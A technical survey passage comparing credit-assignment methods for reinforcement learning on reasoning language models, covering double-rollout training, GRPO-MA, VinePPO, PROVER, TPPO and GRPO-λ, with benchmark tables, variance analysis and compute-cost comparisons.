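Even with longer segments and shared openings, estimating values throughout a response takes a lot of computation when the response is tens of thousands of tokens long. The two small reasoning models tested in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averaged more than 18,000 tokens per response on competition problems. If a response of that length were divided into 100-token steps, VinePPO would need 1,620 continuations, averaging about 9,000 tokens each, to assign credit to the steps. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) consider VinePPO and SPO too computationally demanding for modern reasoning models. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, estimates the value at just one point in each response.

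When a response gets only one estimate, it matters a lot where that estimate is made. *InT* (2026) locates more than 60% of first errors after the 50th step, at widely varying positions, and cites earlier work in which failed attempts were 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successful ones. No fixed position will reliably catch the step that decided the outcome. Qian and colleagues cut near the end of the reasoning and use the estimate to make the reward for the whole response less noisy, rather than to find that step.

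### How double-rollout training works

One update on mathematics problems goes as follows:

1. The policy writes G = 16 responses to each of 128 problems.
2. The program cuts each response at 90% of its reasoning, the long stretch of working that comes before the final solution.
3. The policy writes K = 8 continuations from each cut, and a program grades them.
4. The average of the eight grades replaces the original reward of 0 or 1.
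5. GRPO computes its credit from the 16 averages, and every token of a response gets the same credit, as usual.
6. If a response with a wrong answer ends up with positive credit, one of its correct continuations replaces its ending before the policy trains on it.

Suppose a response goes wrong in its last lines, but six of its eight continuations are correct, so its reward rises from 0 to 0.75. If the group's average is 0.4, the response now gets positive credit, and the policy trains on the original reasoning with a correct ending attached. A response that reached the right answer from an unpromising position keeps its original ending. Qian and colleagues regard such responses as premature guesses, so they want them to get low credit.

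A continuation may use at most 10% of the original reasoning length plus 1,000 tokens, or plus 4,000 for programming. If the original reasoning is 20,000 tokens long, a mathematics continuation gets 3,000 tokens. This limit keeps the extra generation roughly equal to the original generation, but it changes the value being estimated. The model may run out of tokens in cases where it would normally notice a mistake and start again, so the method probably favours reasoning that is almost finished at the cut.

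### Correct answers that the model could not reliably repeat

The method grew out of a test of how reliable final-answer rewards are. Qian and colleagues collected responses to the DAPO problems, a public set of about 17,000 mathematics questions, from two 30-billion-parameter models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. They cut each response 90% of the way through its reasoning, sampled new endings without the token limit, and sorted the results by difficulty and length.

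Agreement was lowest for short correct responses to hard problems, where only 74% of the continuations were correct. Many incorrect responses also had continuations that reached the right answer. In both cases, continuations matched the original outcome more often when the original response was longer.

Qian and colleagues go too far in concluding that rewarding these short responses trains the model on low-quality reasoning. A rate of 74% does not mean that 26% of the answers were guesses. If some of the correct responses came from partial solutions with a value of 1 and the rest from partial solutions with a value of 0.3, then 37% would have come from the lower-value group. If every partial solution had a value of 0.74, few of the answers would be guesses, because the model often fails these problems and reasoning that brings its chance of success to 74% has probably helped.

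The finding is more worrying when training rewards brevity, because the extra reward goes to the least reliable correct responses. A variant of Qian and colleagues' method gives a brevity bonus only to responses whose credit is positive after the continuations. Even with a large bonus, no checkpoint averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. GRPO with a length penalty produced much shorter responses but lost accuracy. At token counts both methods reached, the double-rollout models were more accurate.

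### Results on AIME and LiveCodeBench

The main comparison includes ordinary GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and GRPO with 128, which matches the number of continuations per prompt. Separate runs trained the models on mathematics and on programming. LiveCodeBench (LCB) is a collection of programming problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
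| Nemotron, before training | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.6% | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Nemotron, GRPO | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 72.5% | 70.9% |
| Nemotron, GRPO with 128 responses | 90.8% | 89.0% | 91.9% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Nemotron, double-rollout | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 74.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, before training | 92.5% | 83.8% | 87.1% | 68.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3, GRPO | 93.3% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3, GRPO with 128 responses | 90.4% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
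| Qwen3, double-rollout | 93.3% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 76.8% | 72.1% |

Double-rollout has the highest average in all four combinations of model and subject, but not the highest score in every column. GRPO was 0.2 points ahead for Nemotron on LCB v6, and GRPO with 128 responses was 2 points ahead for Qwen3. Averaged over the three AIME years, double-rollout led ordinary GRPO by 3.0 points for Nemotron and 1.1 for Qwen3.

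The starting scores in the table look sound, since they are all within about a point of those in NVIDIA's report on the model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The report lists the two models at 89.1% and 85.0% on AIME 2025, and at 68.3% and 66.0% on LCB v6.

GRPO with 128 responses is a less convincing baseline. It scored lower than GRPO with 16 responses in most columns, and on LCB v5 Nemotron ended below its starting score. Larger groups should give less noisy updates. NVIDIA reported that its BroRL method, which uses 512 responses per prompt, raised a model's mathematics score from 62.0 to 63.7 and its programming score from 52.7 to 56.6 relative to an earlier recipe. The 128-response runs may have needed different settings or more updates.

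For Nemotron on mathematics, both double-rollout and GRPO peaked after 30 updates, so the headline result of 95.4% did not take fewer updates. In the other three settings, double-rollout peaked after 16 to 30 updates and GRPO after 44 or 45.

### How much of the lead could be noise

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The 3.9-point lead over GRPO on AIME 2026 equals about 1.2 problems.

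Single attempts would be far too noisy to show such a gap. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between random seeds. Averaging over attempts greatly reduces the noise. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), AIME 2024 scores averaged over eight attempts had a standard deviation of 2.0 points for a model with 28% accuracy. In the self-distillation tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.0%, 71.2% and 72.1% on AIME 2026 with three seeds. The noise should be smaller for models above 90%, which solve most problems on nearly every attempt.

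Sampling noise in the test is therefore unlikely to account for all of the 3.9 points. But these figures don't include variation between training runs, and Qian and colleagues appear to have run each setting once.

They also used the test results to choose which checkpoint to report. For each mathematics run, they picked the one with the highest combined score on the three AIME years, and for each programming run, the one with the highest combined LCB score. If a run had eight equally good checkpoints and the noise in each average were 1 point, the best of them would look about 1.4 points better than it was. They applied the same rule to GRPO, so it distorts the comparison less than the absolute scores. The number of updates to the peak also depends on which checkpoint they picked, so a lucky early checkpoint can make a method look faster than it is.

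AIME 2026 is a fairer test than AIME 2024. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), pretraining data contain some of the 2024 problems, whereas both starting models came out in 2025, before the 2026 competition. Nemotron's gains were larger on the 2026 problems than on the 2024 ones, but Qwen3's lead over GRPO on AIME 2026 was only 1 point.

### What happens to the text after the cut

Qian and colleagues varied the position of the cut and the number of continuations, K, using Nemotron and the mathematics problems. The standard method keeps 90% of the reasoning and uses K = 8.

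| Variant | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 93.8% |
| Cut at 50% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Cut at 75% | 92.5% | 91.5% | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Cut at 99% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| K = 1 | 91.7% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| K = 2 | 92.7% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| K = 4 | 92.7% | 91.7% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| K = 16 | 91.5% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 93.2% |

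Training with a cut at 25% or earlier made the model worse than it was before training. With a cut at 99%, the reasoning often already contains the answer, so nearly all continuations agree with the original response and the result is close to ordinary GRPO. Between these extremes, the differences are small enough to be noise.

The failure of early cuts has a simple explanation. Call the text up to the cut h, the original ending t and the group's average b. The new reward comes from fresh continuations of h and does not depend on t, so the average update to the original ending is zero:

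$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(h)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(t\mid h)\,\big|\,h\big]=0 .$$

The text before the cut gets the right credit on average, with less noise than before. The text after the cut gets only noise, regardless of its quality. A cut 90% of the way through the response affects only the last tenth, but a cut at 25% affects three quarters of the reasoning. With a cut at the very start, none of the response would influence its own reward.

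Replacing wrong endings restores some of the missing signal. After a replacement, every response with positive credit ends correctly, so training pushes the policy towards correct endings from promising partial solutions. The credit for the text before the cut stays the same. Replacement could matter a great deal when the cut comes at 50%, because the second half of the reasoning then has no other useful signal. The variant with the 50% cut still did almost as well as the standard one.

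Qian and colleagues report that replacing endings helps but give no figures for training without it. They describe the K = 1 variant as equivalent to GRPO, and its three scores are identical to GRPO's in the main table, so it does not provide the missing comparison. A real run with one continuation would differ from GRPO, since the reward would come from a new ending, not the one in the training data. The 2.1-point gain from K = 1 to K = 2 therefore combines the effects of averaging and replacing endings. Going from two continuations to eight added only 0.9 points, and 16 did slightly worse than eight.

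### A less noisy reward is not step-level credit

The estimated value at the cut is a better reward for the response, but it gives every step the same credit. Cutting the four-step divisor solution after step 3, where the value is 0.9, gives all four steps a credit of 0.5 if the estimate is exact and the group average is 0.4. GRPO without scaling would give them 0.6. The opening restatement, whose true advantage is zero, still gets as much credit as the reduction to the divisors of 60.

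The noise in that credit has two sources. The same partial solution sometimes leads to a right answer and sometimes to a wrong one, and the steps that the policy might take before the cut also vary. Averaging over continuations from the cut removes only the first source of noise.

Suppose again that 37.5% of partial solutions at the cut have a value of 0.9 and the rest have a value of 0.1. The variance of a response's reward then divides as follows:

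$$\underbrace{0.24}_{\text{final reward}} = \underbrace{0.15}_{\text{differences at the cut}} + \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{luck of the ending}} .$$

| Credit for the opening restatement | Variance |
|---|---|
| Final reward minus 0.4 | 0.240 |
| Average of 8 continuations from the cut, minus 0.4 | 0.161 |
| Exact value at the cut, minus 0.4 | 0.150 |
| VinePPO's difference of values, K = 9 | 0.053 |

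In this example, 77.5% of the continuations from correct responses would also be correct, close to the 74% that Qian and colleagues found in their least reliable group. About a third of the total noise can be removed there. This share is smaller for long responses and easy problems, where the outcome is nearly settled by the time of the cut. VinePPO reduces the variance much further because its difference of values leaves out everything that happens after the step.

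Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, remove the randomness of the final answer without sampling any continuations. Their method, VeriFree, appends the known answer to the model's reasoning and uses the probability that the model assigns to that answer as the reward. If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the exact value of the partial solution at the end of the reasoning. They prove that, compared with sampling the answer, this keeps the gradient the same on average and cannot increase its variance.

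Their update for reasoning z and the known answer y* to a problem x is

$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)\big] .$$

The last term trains the model to give the right answer after this reasoning. Without it, the gradient would be incomplete in the same way as the double-rollout update is without replacement. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 46.9% after training with VeriFree, against 47.0% after training with a separate model as the grader. The calculation takes little compute because the answer is short. It would not work from a cut at 90% of a long piece of reasoning, since the rest of the reasoning can take countless forms.

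### Several answers for each line of thought

Wang, Huang and colleagues' GRPO-MA, from *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (ICML 2026), also branches once per response, but it assigns separate credit to the text before and after the branching point. The policy writes G "thoughts", each ending at a fixed marker, and then K answers after each thought. A thought's estimated value is the average grade of its K answers.

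GRPO-MA then applies GRPO's formula twice, once to the G estimated values to compute each thought's credit, and once to all G × K grades to compute each answer's credit. This fixes the main defect of cutting early, because the text after the cut gets credit based on its own result.

That matters for mathematics, where the cut in GRPO-MA comes much earlier than in double-rollout. Wang and colleagues tell the model to state the relevant theorems and a plan in the "thought", without calculation. The "answer" contains all the calculations and the final number. The model can easily make mistakes even after writing a good plan. With four answers per thought, the grades had an average variance of 0.096, against a maximum of 0.25.

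The answer's credit still isn't a step advantage. If a thought has a value of 0.9 and the average over all grades is 0.4, a correct answer gets 0.6 before scaling, although it raised the value by only 0.1. Subtracting the thought's value, as SPO-tree does by comparing siblings, would give 0.1.

### Why more thoughts do not make one thought's credit exact

Wang and colleagues ask how the noise in the credit for a given thought changes with the number of thoughts and the number of answers. Let v_i be the true value of thought i, and let s_i² be the variance of a single grade after it, which is v_i(1 − v_i) for right-or-wrong grading. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true values within the group, and z_i the number of standard deviations by which v_i differs from the group's mean. Their approximation for the variance of the credit is

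$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_i]\approx\frac{1}{K\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\Big(\mathbf{1}[i=j]-\frac{1}{G}-\frac{z_i z_j}{G-1}\Big)^2 s_j^2 .$$

As G grows, the terms for the other thoughts shrink until their sum disappears. The term for thought i itself does not, which leaves a floor:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat A_i]\;\to\;\frac{s_i^2}{K\sigma_\pi^2}\quad\text{as } G\to\infty ,$$

where σ_π² is the variance of true values over all the thoughts that the policy might write. Additional thoughts make the group's mean and spread more precise, but they provide no further evidence about how good this thought is. Only more answers to it do that, and they reduce the variance in proportion to 1/K.

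The result assumes that thoughts are independent samples, that answers are independent given their thought, that the sampling temperature is fixed, that the thoughts differ in true value, and that there is no critic. The formula is also a first-order approximation that becomes accurate as K grows, although its most striking use is at K = 1.

The example with values of 0.9 and 0.1 shows how far off the formula can be. For a thought with a value of 0.9, it gives a floor of 0.09/0.15 = 0.6 at K = 1. But single grades vary more than true values do, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation, and the exact limit is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. At K = 4 the formula is closer, giving 0.15 when the exact limit is 0.13, so there is a floor in both cases.

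Sampling more answers per thought can't reduce the noise in one thought's credit below a floor, but averaging over more thoughts still reduces the noise in the update, because independent errors average out. In the same example, before GRPO's scaling, the mean squared credit of thoughts is 0.24 with one answer each and 0.15 + 0.09/4 = 0.17 with four. With 16 answers in total, averaging over 16 thoughts with one answer each gives 0.24/16 = 0.015, while averaging over four thoughts with four answers each gives 0.17/4 = 0.043, almost three times as much. Independent thoughts therefore give a less noisy update to the thought tokens for the same number of answers, so the argument for branching has to be that it takes less compute.

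### Four thoughts with four answers against sixteen thoughts

Wang and colleagues tested both allocations. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, is a small model that also accepts images. They trained it on 1,000 DAPO problems. For mathematics, they reported results from the last checkpoint to avoid selecting one by its test score, and they sampled 100 responses per AIME problem. A gradient spike is an update whose gradient is more than ten times the run's average.

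| Thoughts × answers | Time per update | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, solved within 32 attempts | GSM8K | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 1 | 111 s | 2.1% | 20.3% | 62.5% | 5 |
| 8 × 1 | 140 s | 2.2% | 21.3% | 64.7% | 13 |
| 16 × 1 | 225 s | 2.9% | 21.7% | 65.1% | 15 |
| 4 × 4 | 133 s | 3.4% | 27.6% | 70.6% | 5 |

Sampling four answers for each of four thoughts (4 × 4) took 59% as long per update as sampling 16 separate thoughts with one answer each (16 × 1), and gave higher accuracy in every column. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a stronger text-only model, the accuracy gap almost vanished, with mathematics scores of 18.1% for 4 × 4 and 17.9% for 16 × 1. Updates took 135 and 246 seconds, respectively. The safer reading is that 4 × 4 matches the accuracy of 16 × 1 in a little over half the time per update.

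The cause is less clear. Wang and colleagues link the stability of GRPO-MA to the lower variance of its credit. But 4 × 1, which has the noisiest credit per thought, had just as few gradient spikes in mathematics and fewer on programming problems (6 against 10). The number of spikes seems to rise with the number of thoughts. The spike threshold also depends on each run's own average, so a run with generally small gradients can have more spikes without being less stable.

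Another likely cause of the gain over 4 × 1 is that more problems produced a usable signal. When no answer is rewarded, all the credit is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. At least one answer was rewarded on only 19% of the mathematics problems with 4 × 1, compared with 35% with 4 × 4 and 43% with 16 × 1. But 4 × 4 did as well as 16 × 1 despite producing a signal on fewer problems, so the separate credit for answers, or the precision that Wang and colleagues emphasise, may also have helped.

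### Step-level credit from one place in a response

A single branching point can provide step-level credit if the method trains on the differences between the continuations sampled from it. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) return to one step of an incorrect response and sample four new continuations. They compare these continuations only with one another and leave the shared text out of the update. This method gives informative credit to the text after the cut, whereas double-rollout gives it to the text before. The batch for each problem also includes four ordinary responses.

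Returning to a random step worked about as well as GRPO overall, but returning to the point just before the mistake the model identified as its first gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and on 6 of 10 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Much of the gain came from science and common-sense questions. On the Olympiad problems most like the training data, Qwen2.5-14B scored 25.5% with this method, 25.0% with GRPO and 26.0% before any training.

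The model's judgement of its own mistakes was also unreliable. On programming problems, about half of the chosen points came after the first mistake, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time from a point before the mistake, and 16.3% of the time from a point after it.

A method can also compute VinePPO's difference of values for just one segment of a response. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that act in a simulated household, shop on a website or search for information. A judge model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and proposes one segment that may have decided the outcome. The policy then writes K continuations from the start of the segment and K from its end. If the success rate is higher from the end,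 the segment's tokens get the difference, multiplied by a constant, on top of their GRPO credit. The other tokens keep their GRPO credit unchanged.

This method, PROVER, improved on GRPO's average score by a relative 9.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model. The judge's output isn't used directly in the credit, so a bad proposal mostly wastes continuations. But Jung and colleagues discard negative differences, which biases the credit upward. With K = 8, a segment that has no effect and a value of 0.5 at both ends still gets an average bonus of about 0.1 before multiplication, because only the differences that are positive by chance count. VinePPO avoids this bias by keeping both positive and negative differences.

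## Compute cost and comparisons at equal budget

PROVER evaluates one segment per response, while VinePPO evaluates every line. They differ greatly in compute, which depends on how many times a method cuts the response, where it cuts and how many continuations it samples from each cut.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a method cuts a response of L tokens after a fraction f of its length. The continuations come from the same policy as the original ending, so on average they are as long as the text they replace, (1 − f)L tokens. With n equal steps and K continuations at each of the n − 1 boundaries between them, the total is

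$$\frac{\text{extra tokens}}{L}=K\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{j}{n}\Big)=\frac{K(n-1)}{2}.$$

| Cuts | K | Extra generation, in multiples of the response |
|---|---|---|
| One cut at 90% | 8 | 0.8 |
| One cut at 50% | 8 | 4 |
| Three equal segments | 9 | 9 |
| Ten equal steps | 9 | 40.5 |
| 100 equal steps | 9 | 445.5 |

The formula leaves out the prompt, because the other responses to the same question already give an estimate of its value. VinePPO also samples from the prompt, which adds another K rollouts. For 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the double-rollout method's length limit restricts extra generation to at most 1.2 times the original.

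Uneven response lengths increase the total. If every step has c tokens and gets K rollouts, a response of length L needs about KL²/2c extra tokens. If half the responses have 5,000 tokens and half have 15,000, the total is 25% higher than if all had 10,000, and 90% of the extra tokens go to the long half. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so most of the sampling would go to responses with wrong answers.

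Tokens in a tree have to be counted differently, because the policy also trains on the branches. The 6-6-6 tree of Guo and colleagues has 6 segments in its first layer and 36 in its second, and ends in 216 responses. With 30 tokens per segment, the first two layers take 42 × 30 = 1,260 tokens. The first 60 tokens of 216 independent responses would take 12,960. The tree therefore saves 11,700 tokens, or about 54 per response, however long the responses are.

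That helps on GSM8K, where responses are short, but would make a negligible difference for long reasoning. The 600-token segments used on MATH save 1,083 tokens per response.

| Length of each response | Tokens saved, 30-token segments | Tokens saved, 600-token segments |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27% | – |
| 2,000 | 2.7% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 1.4% | 27% |
| 18,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

The share of tokens a tree saves can't exceed the share of the response that comes before its last split. Even with the 54% saving, the tree for one question takes 198,000 tokens, as many as 99 separate 2,000-token responses.

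### Why time rises less than the token count

VinePPO's updates took 1.9 to 4.8 times as long as PPO's, far less than these multiples suggest. This is partly because a GPU can generate many responses in parallel. It has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce one token for one response, but it can use the same read for many others, so extra responses add little time until the GPU is fully busy.

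Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much idle capacity an ordinary GRPO run can have in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 256 responses in one large batch and then computed gradients in small portions, because generation needs much less memory per response than training does. This cut training time on MATH from 38.9 hours to 6.9 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Skipping responses with near-zero credit cut it further to 6.6 hours, with an accuracy of 27.2% instead of 27.6%. The standard implementation sampled in very small batches, so this speedup is close to a best case. On a system that already keeps its GPUs full, training time should rise roughly in proportion to tokens.

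Continuations from the same partial solution share its cached computations, so the software processes that text once instead of K times. With enough GPUs, a method could sample all the continuations of a response in parallel, in about the time the longest one takes. This would at most roughly double the generation time, though GPU-hours would still grow.

VinePPO never trains on its continuations, so they increase its arithmetic by a smaller factor than its token count. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. A response that the policy trains on twice therefore takes 2 + 12 = 14 operations per parameter for each token, and a critic of the same size adds another 14. With ten steps and K = 9, the continuations contain 40.5 times as many tokens as the response, so they add 40.5 × 2 = 81 operations per parameter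 for each response token. VinePPO then generates 41.5 times as many tokens as GRPO but does only 6.8 times as much arithmetic, and 3.4 times as much as PPO. The ratio of running times can be higher, since GPUs are usually less efficient at generating text than at training on it.

### What each comparison held equal

A comparison at equal numbers of training responses or gradient updates ignores the compute used to generate continuations, so it makes rollout methods look more efficient than they are. It is still the right comparison when problems with known answers are the scarce resource. A comparison at equal generated tokens includes the continuations but may overstate their compute, because a continuation used only for grading takes much less compute than a response the policy trains on.

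A comparison at equal running time counts everything a method does, but it also depends on the quality of the software, as the sixfold speed-up for GRPO shows. Guo and colleagues included evaluation in their timings and evaluated every ten iterations, so a method with quicker iterations spent a larger share of its time on evaluation. This probably put GRPO at a slight disadvantage.

| Comparison | Held equal | Left unequal |
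|---|---|---|
| VinePPO and PPO or GRPO | Responses per question | Generated tokens, time per update |
| SPO and GRPO | Elapsed time | The token mask, which only SPO used |
| TreeRPO and GRPO | Starting model | Up to 512 responses per question against 8 |
| TreeRL and independent responses | Generated tokens, roughly | 30 responses to train on against 16 |
| TreeAdv and GRPO | Responses per question | Generated tokens, since a tree writes shared text once |
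| Double-rollout and GRPO with 16 responses | Responses to train on | Generated tokens, about 1.8 to 1 |
| Double-rollout and GRPO with 128 responses | Graded endings per prompt | Generated tokens, about 1 to 4.4 |
| GRPO-MA, 4 × 4 and 16 × 1 | Answers per prompt | Generated tokens, time per update |
| Progress rewards and outcome rewards | Updates | Continuations sampled to label the PRM's data |

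None of these comparisons holds everything equal. In the double-rollout study, the 16 responses and 128 short continuations take about as many tokens as 29 full responses. The study compares this with GRPO using 16 responses, which had a smaller token budget, and GRPO using 128, which had a much larger one. It lacks a GRPO run with about 30 responses, which would have been easy to add and would have nearly matched the token budget.

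Zhang checked a non-random sample of 42 papers on credit assignment for this kind of problem. Forty included a whole-response baseline, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Twenty-one quantified their method's overhead. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, so for most of the field nobody knows how much a result would change with another random seed.

### The same tokens spent on more responses

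Zhang also asks whether a fixed compute budget is better used on many responses with crude credit or on fewer with precise credit, and reports that no paper answers this systematically.

Let S be the variance of the final reward for one prompt. Whole-response credit has a mean square of S at every step, or nS summed over n steps. Exact step advantages have a total of only S, because they are unpredictable changes that add up to the final reward minus the prompt's value. If the outcome becomes settled at an even pace, estimating each value from K continuations adds sampling error of nS/K. Step-level credit therefore reduces the total by a factor of

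$$\frac{nS}{S+nS/K}=\frac{nK}{n+K},$$

which is always less than K. The alternative is to spend the same budget on more responses and average over them, which reduces the noise in proportion to their number.

| Design | Noise reduction from step credit | From more responses, equal tokens | From more responses, equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 segments, K = 4 | 1.7 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 steps, K = 9 | 4.7 | 41.5 | 6.8 |
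| 100 steps, K = 9 | 8.3 | 446.5 | 65 |

For the same number of tokens, sampling more responses is much better than running rollouts from intermediate states. For the same amount of arithmetic, the two are close when each response is cut into a few segments, but sampling more responses is much better when it is cut into 100 steps. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes the better use of compute as responses get longer. By this calculation, that could only be true for methods that keep the number of cuts small.

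The calculation assumes that different steps push the parameters in unrelated directions and that each extra response is as useful as the last. The second assumption is doubtful because larger batches bring diminishing returns and problems with known answers run out. In the double-rollout experiments, GRPO with 128 responses mostly did worse than GRPO with 16, although noise reduction alone should have made it better. The table shows that noise reduction by itself is a poor argument for sampling at every line, and that the methods need to beat a GRPO run with the same budget. It doesn't show that step-level credit is a waste.

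Methods that use rollouts for step-level credit also need to beat a well-tuned baseline. Huang and colleagues removed GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and accuracy on MATH rose from 27.2% to 31.4% for their smallest model, from 54.0% to 56.8% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 64.6% to 66.4% at 3 billion. Training also took less time, although the largest model got worse on GSM8K, which they did not train on. SPO's token mask also improved GRPO without any continuations from intermediate states. These gains are as large as many that researchers attribute to better credit assignment.

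Independent tests of VinePPO by Prakash and Buvanesh, and of two tree methods by Shen and colleagues, also produced less favourable results than the original papers reported.

### A critic that accumulates evidence

Three recent methods are designed to improve credit assignment without sampling continuations during reinforcement learning. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to using a critic and changes how it represents values. A standard critic predicts the value of each partial solution separately. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far and converts the sum to a probability.

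The justification is Bayes' rule. If V is the value before token a and V′ the value after it, then

$$\log\frac{V'}{1-V'}-\log\frac{V}{1-V}=\log\frac{P(a\mid s,\ \text{success})}{P(a\mid s,\ \text{failure})}.$$

In the divisor problem, reducing the question to divisors of 60 raises the value from 0.4 to 0.9, so the odds of success rise from 2:3 to 9:1, a factor of 13.5. The step is therefore 13.5 times as common in successful continuations of the restatement as in failed ones, and the critic's output over that step should add up to log 13.5, or about 2.6. The final reward is still the only training signal, and nothing guarantees that the critic learns the true increments.

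The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with eight responses per prompt. VAPO and SPPO are other recent variants of PPO.

| Starting model | GRPO | PPO | VAPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 45.9% |

For the 8B model, TPPO beat every other method on all seven benchmarks. With only one response per prompt, it averaged 44.9%, well above both PPO's 37.4% and GRPO's result with eight responses.

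These gains are surprisingly large for a change to the critic. The main experiments used λ = 1, where the critic only supplies a baseline, and by the earlier arithmetic even a perfect baseline removes little more noise than a reasonably good one. The standard critic was probably worse than that, since PPO scored slightly below GRPO here but clearly above it in the VinePPO experiments.

The critic's own test results are less impressive than the accuracies. Wang and colleagues estimated values at nine points in each response from 128 continuations per point, about 5.9 million in all, and checked whether the critic predicted the direction of each change in value. With the policy held fixed, TPPO's critic was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. Leaving out the noisiest changes raised TPPO's figure to only 53.9%. Noise in the reference values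 lowers all these scores, but the critic still seems to provide very little information about which steps helped.

Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the right sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This is weak evidence about step-level credit, because when the reward is 0 or 1 and the true value lies strictly between them, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives the right sign. TPPO's predictions stay in that range by construction. The standard critic is unbounded, so it can predict 1.1 for a correct response and make the credit negative. Part of the gain must come from fixing this. An ablation with a bounded standard critic improved on PPO but remained behind TPPO.

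TPPO also outperformed PPO when λ was 0 and the credit for a segment was the change in the critic's predictions. VinePPO uses the same formula with continuations in place of the critic, and its experiments did not include the critic version. Wang and colleagues did not train a rollout method for comparison, so it is not yet known whether sampling would add anything to a critic like this one.

### Eligibility traces without a critic

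An eligibility trace is a fading record of recent actions that lets a later signal update all of them at once. PPO's method of spreading credit can be rewritten in this form. If δ_t is the change in prediction at token t, the discount factor is 1 and A_t is PPO's advantage, then

$$\sum_t A_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\sum_t\delta_t\sum_{l=0}^{t}\lambda^l\,\nabla\log\pi(a_{t-l}\mid s_{t-l}).$$

In *GRPO-λ*, Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) use the right-hand side without a critic by replacing every δ_t with GRPO's credit for the whole response. They noticed no significant difference in running time from GRPO. The table averages accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets.

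| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 33.4% | 34.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 33.5% | 36.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 3B | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 42.9% | 45.1% |

Better credit assignment probably doesn't explain these gains. Since δ is the same at every token, a token's weight depends only on its distance from the end, not on whether its step was useful. At λ = 0.99, before clipping, the last token gets 1 times the response's credit, a token 69 places earlier gets about 50 times, and tokens more than a few hundred places from the end get nearly 100 times.

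A simpler variant reverses the weights, so that the opening tokens count least. It did about as well, so the weighting is probably not what helps. Parthasarathi and colleagues also limit negative credit to −0.1 because large negative updates made training unstable, and such a limit can change the results by itself. They acknowledge that GRPO-λ trains less stably than GRPO.

The accuracies are also low. The R1-distilled 1.5B model reached 71.6% on MATH500 with GRPO-λ, but Guo and colleagues measured 83.8% for the same model before any reinforcement learning, with a 32K context. This difference is larger than the gain from GRPO-λ, and a shorter response limit or the preliminary fine-tuning may account for it. Parthasarathi and colleagues dismiss VinePPO as needing much more compute, and their main experiments compare GRPO-λ only with GRPO.

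### Corrections that the model proposes itself

Unlike the other methods, the one in *InT* uses the written solutions that come with many training problems. The model gets a problem, its own failed attempt and a reference solution. It checks the attempt line by line, picks the first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. Comparing the attempt with the reference solution is easier than solving the problem, so the model can often do this for problems it can't solve.

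Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the text before the mistake followed by the correction, but on nothing after the correction. Ordinary GRPO comes next. In a test on 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once, compared with 111 when fine-tuning also included the rest of a successful solution.

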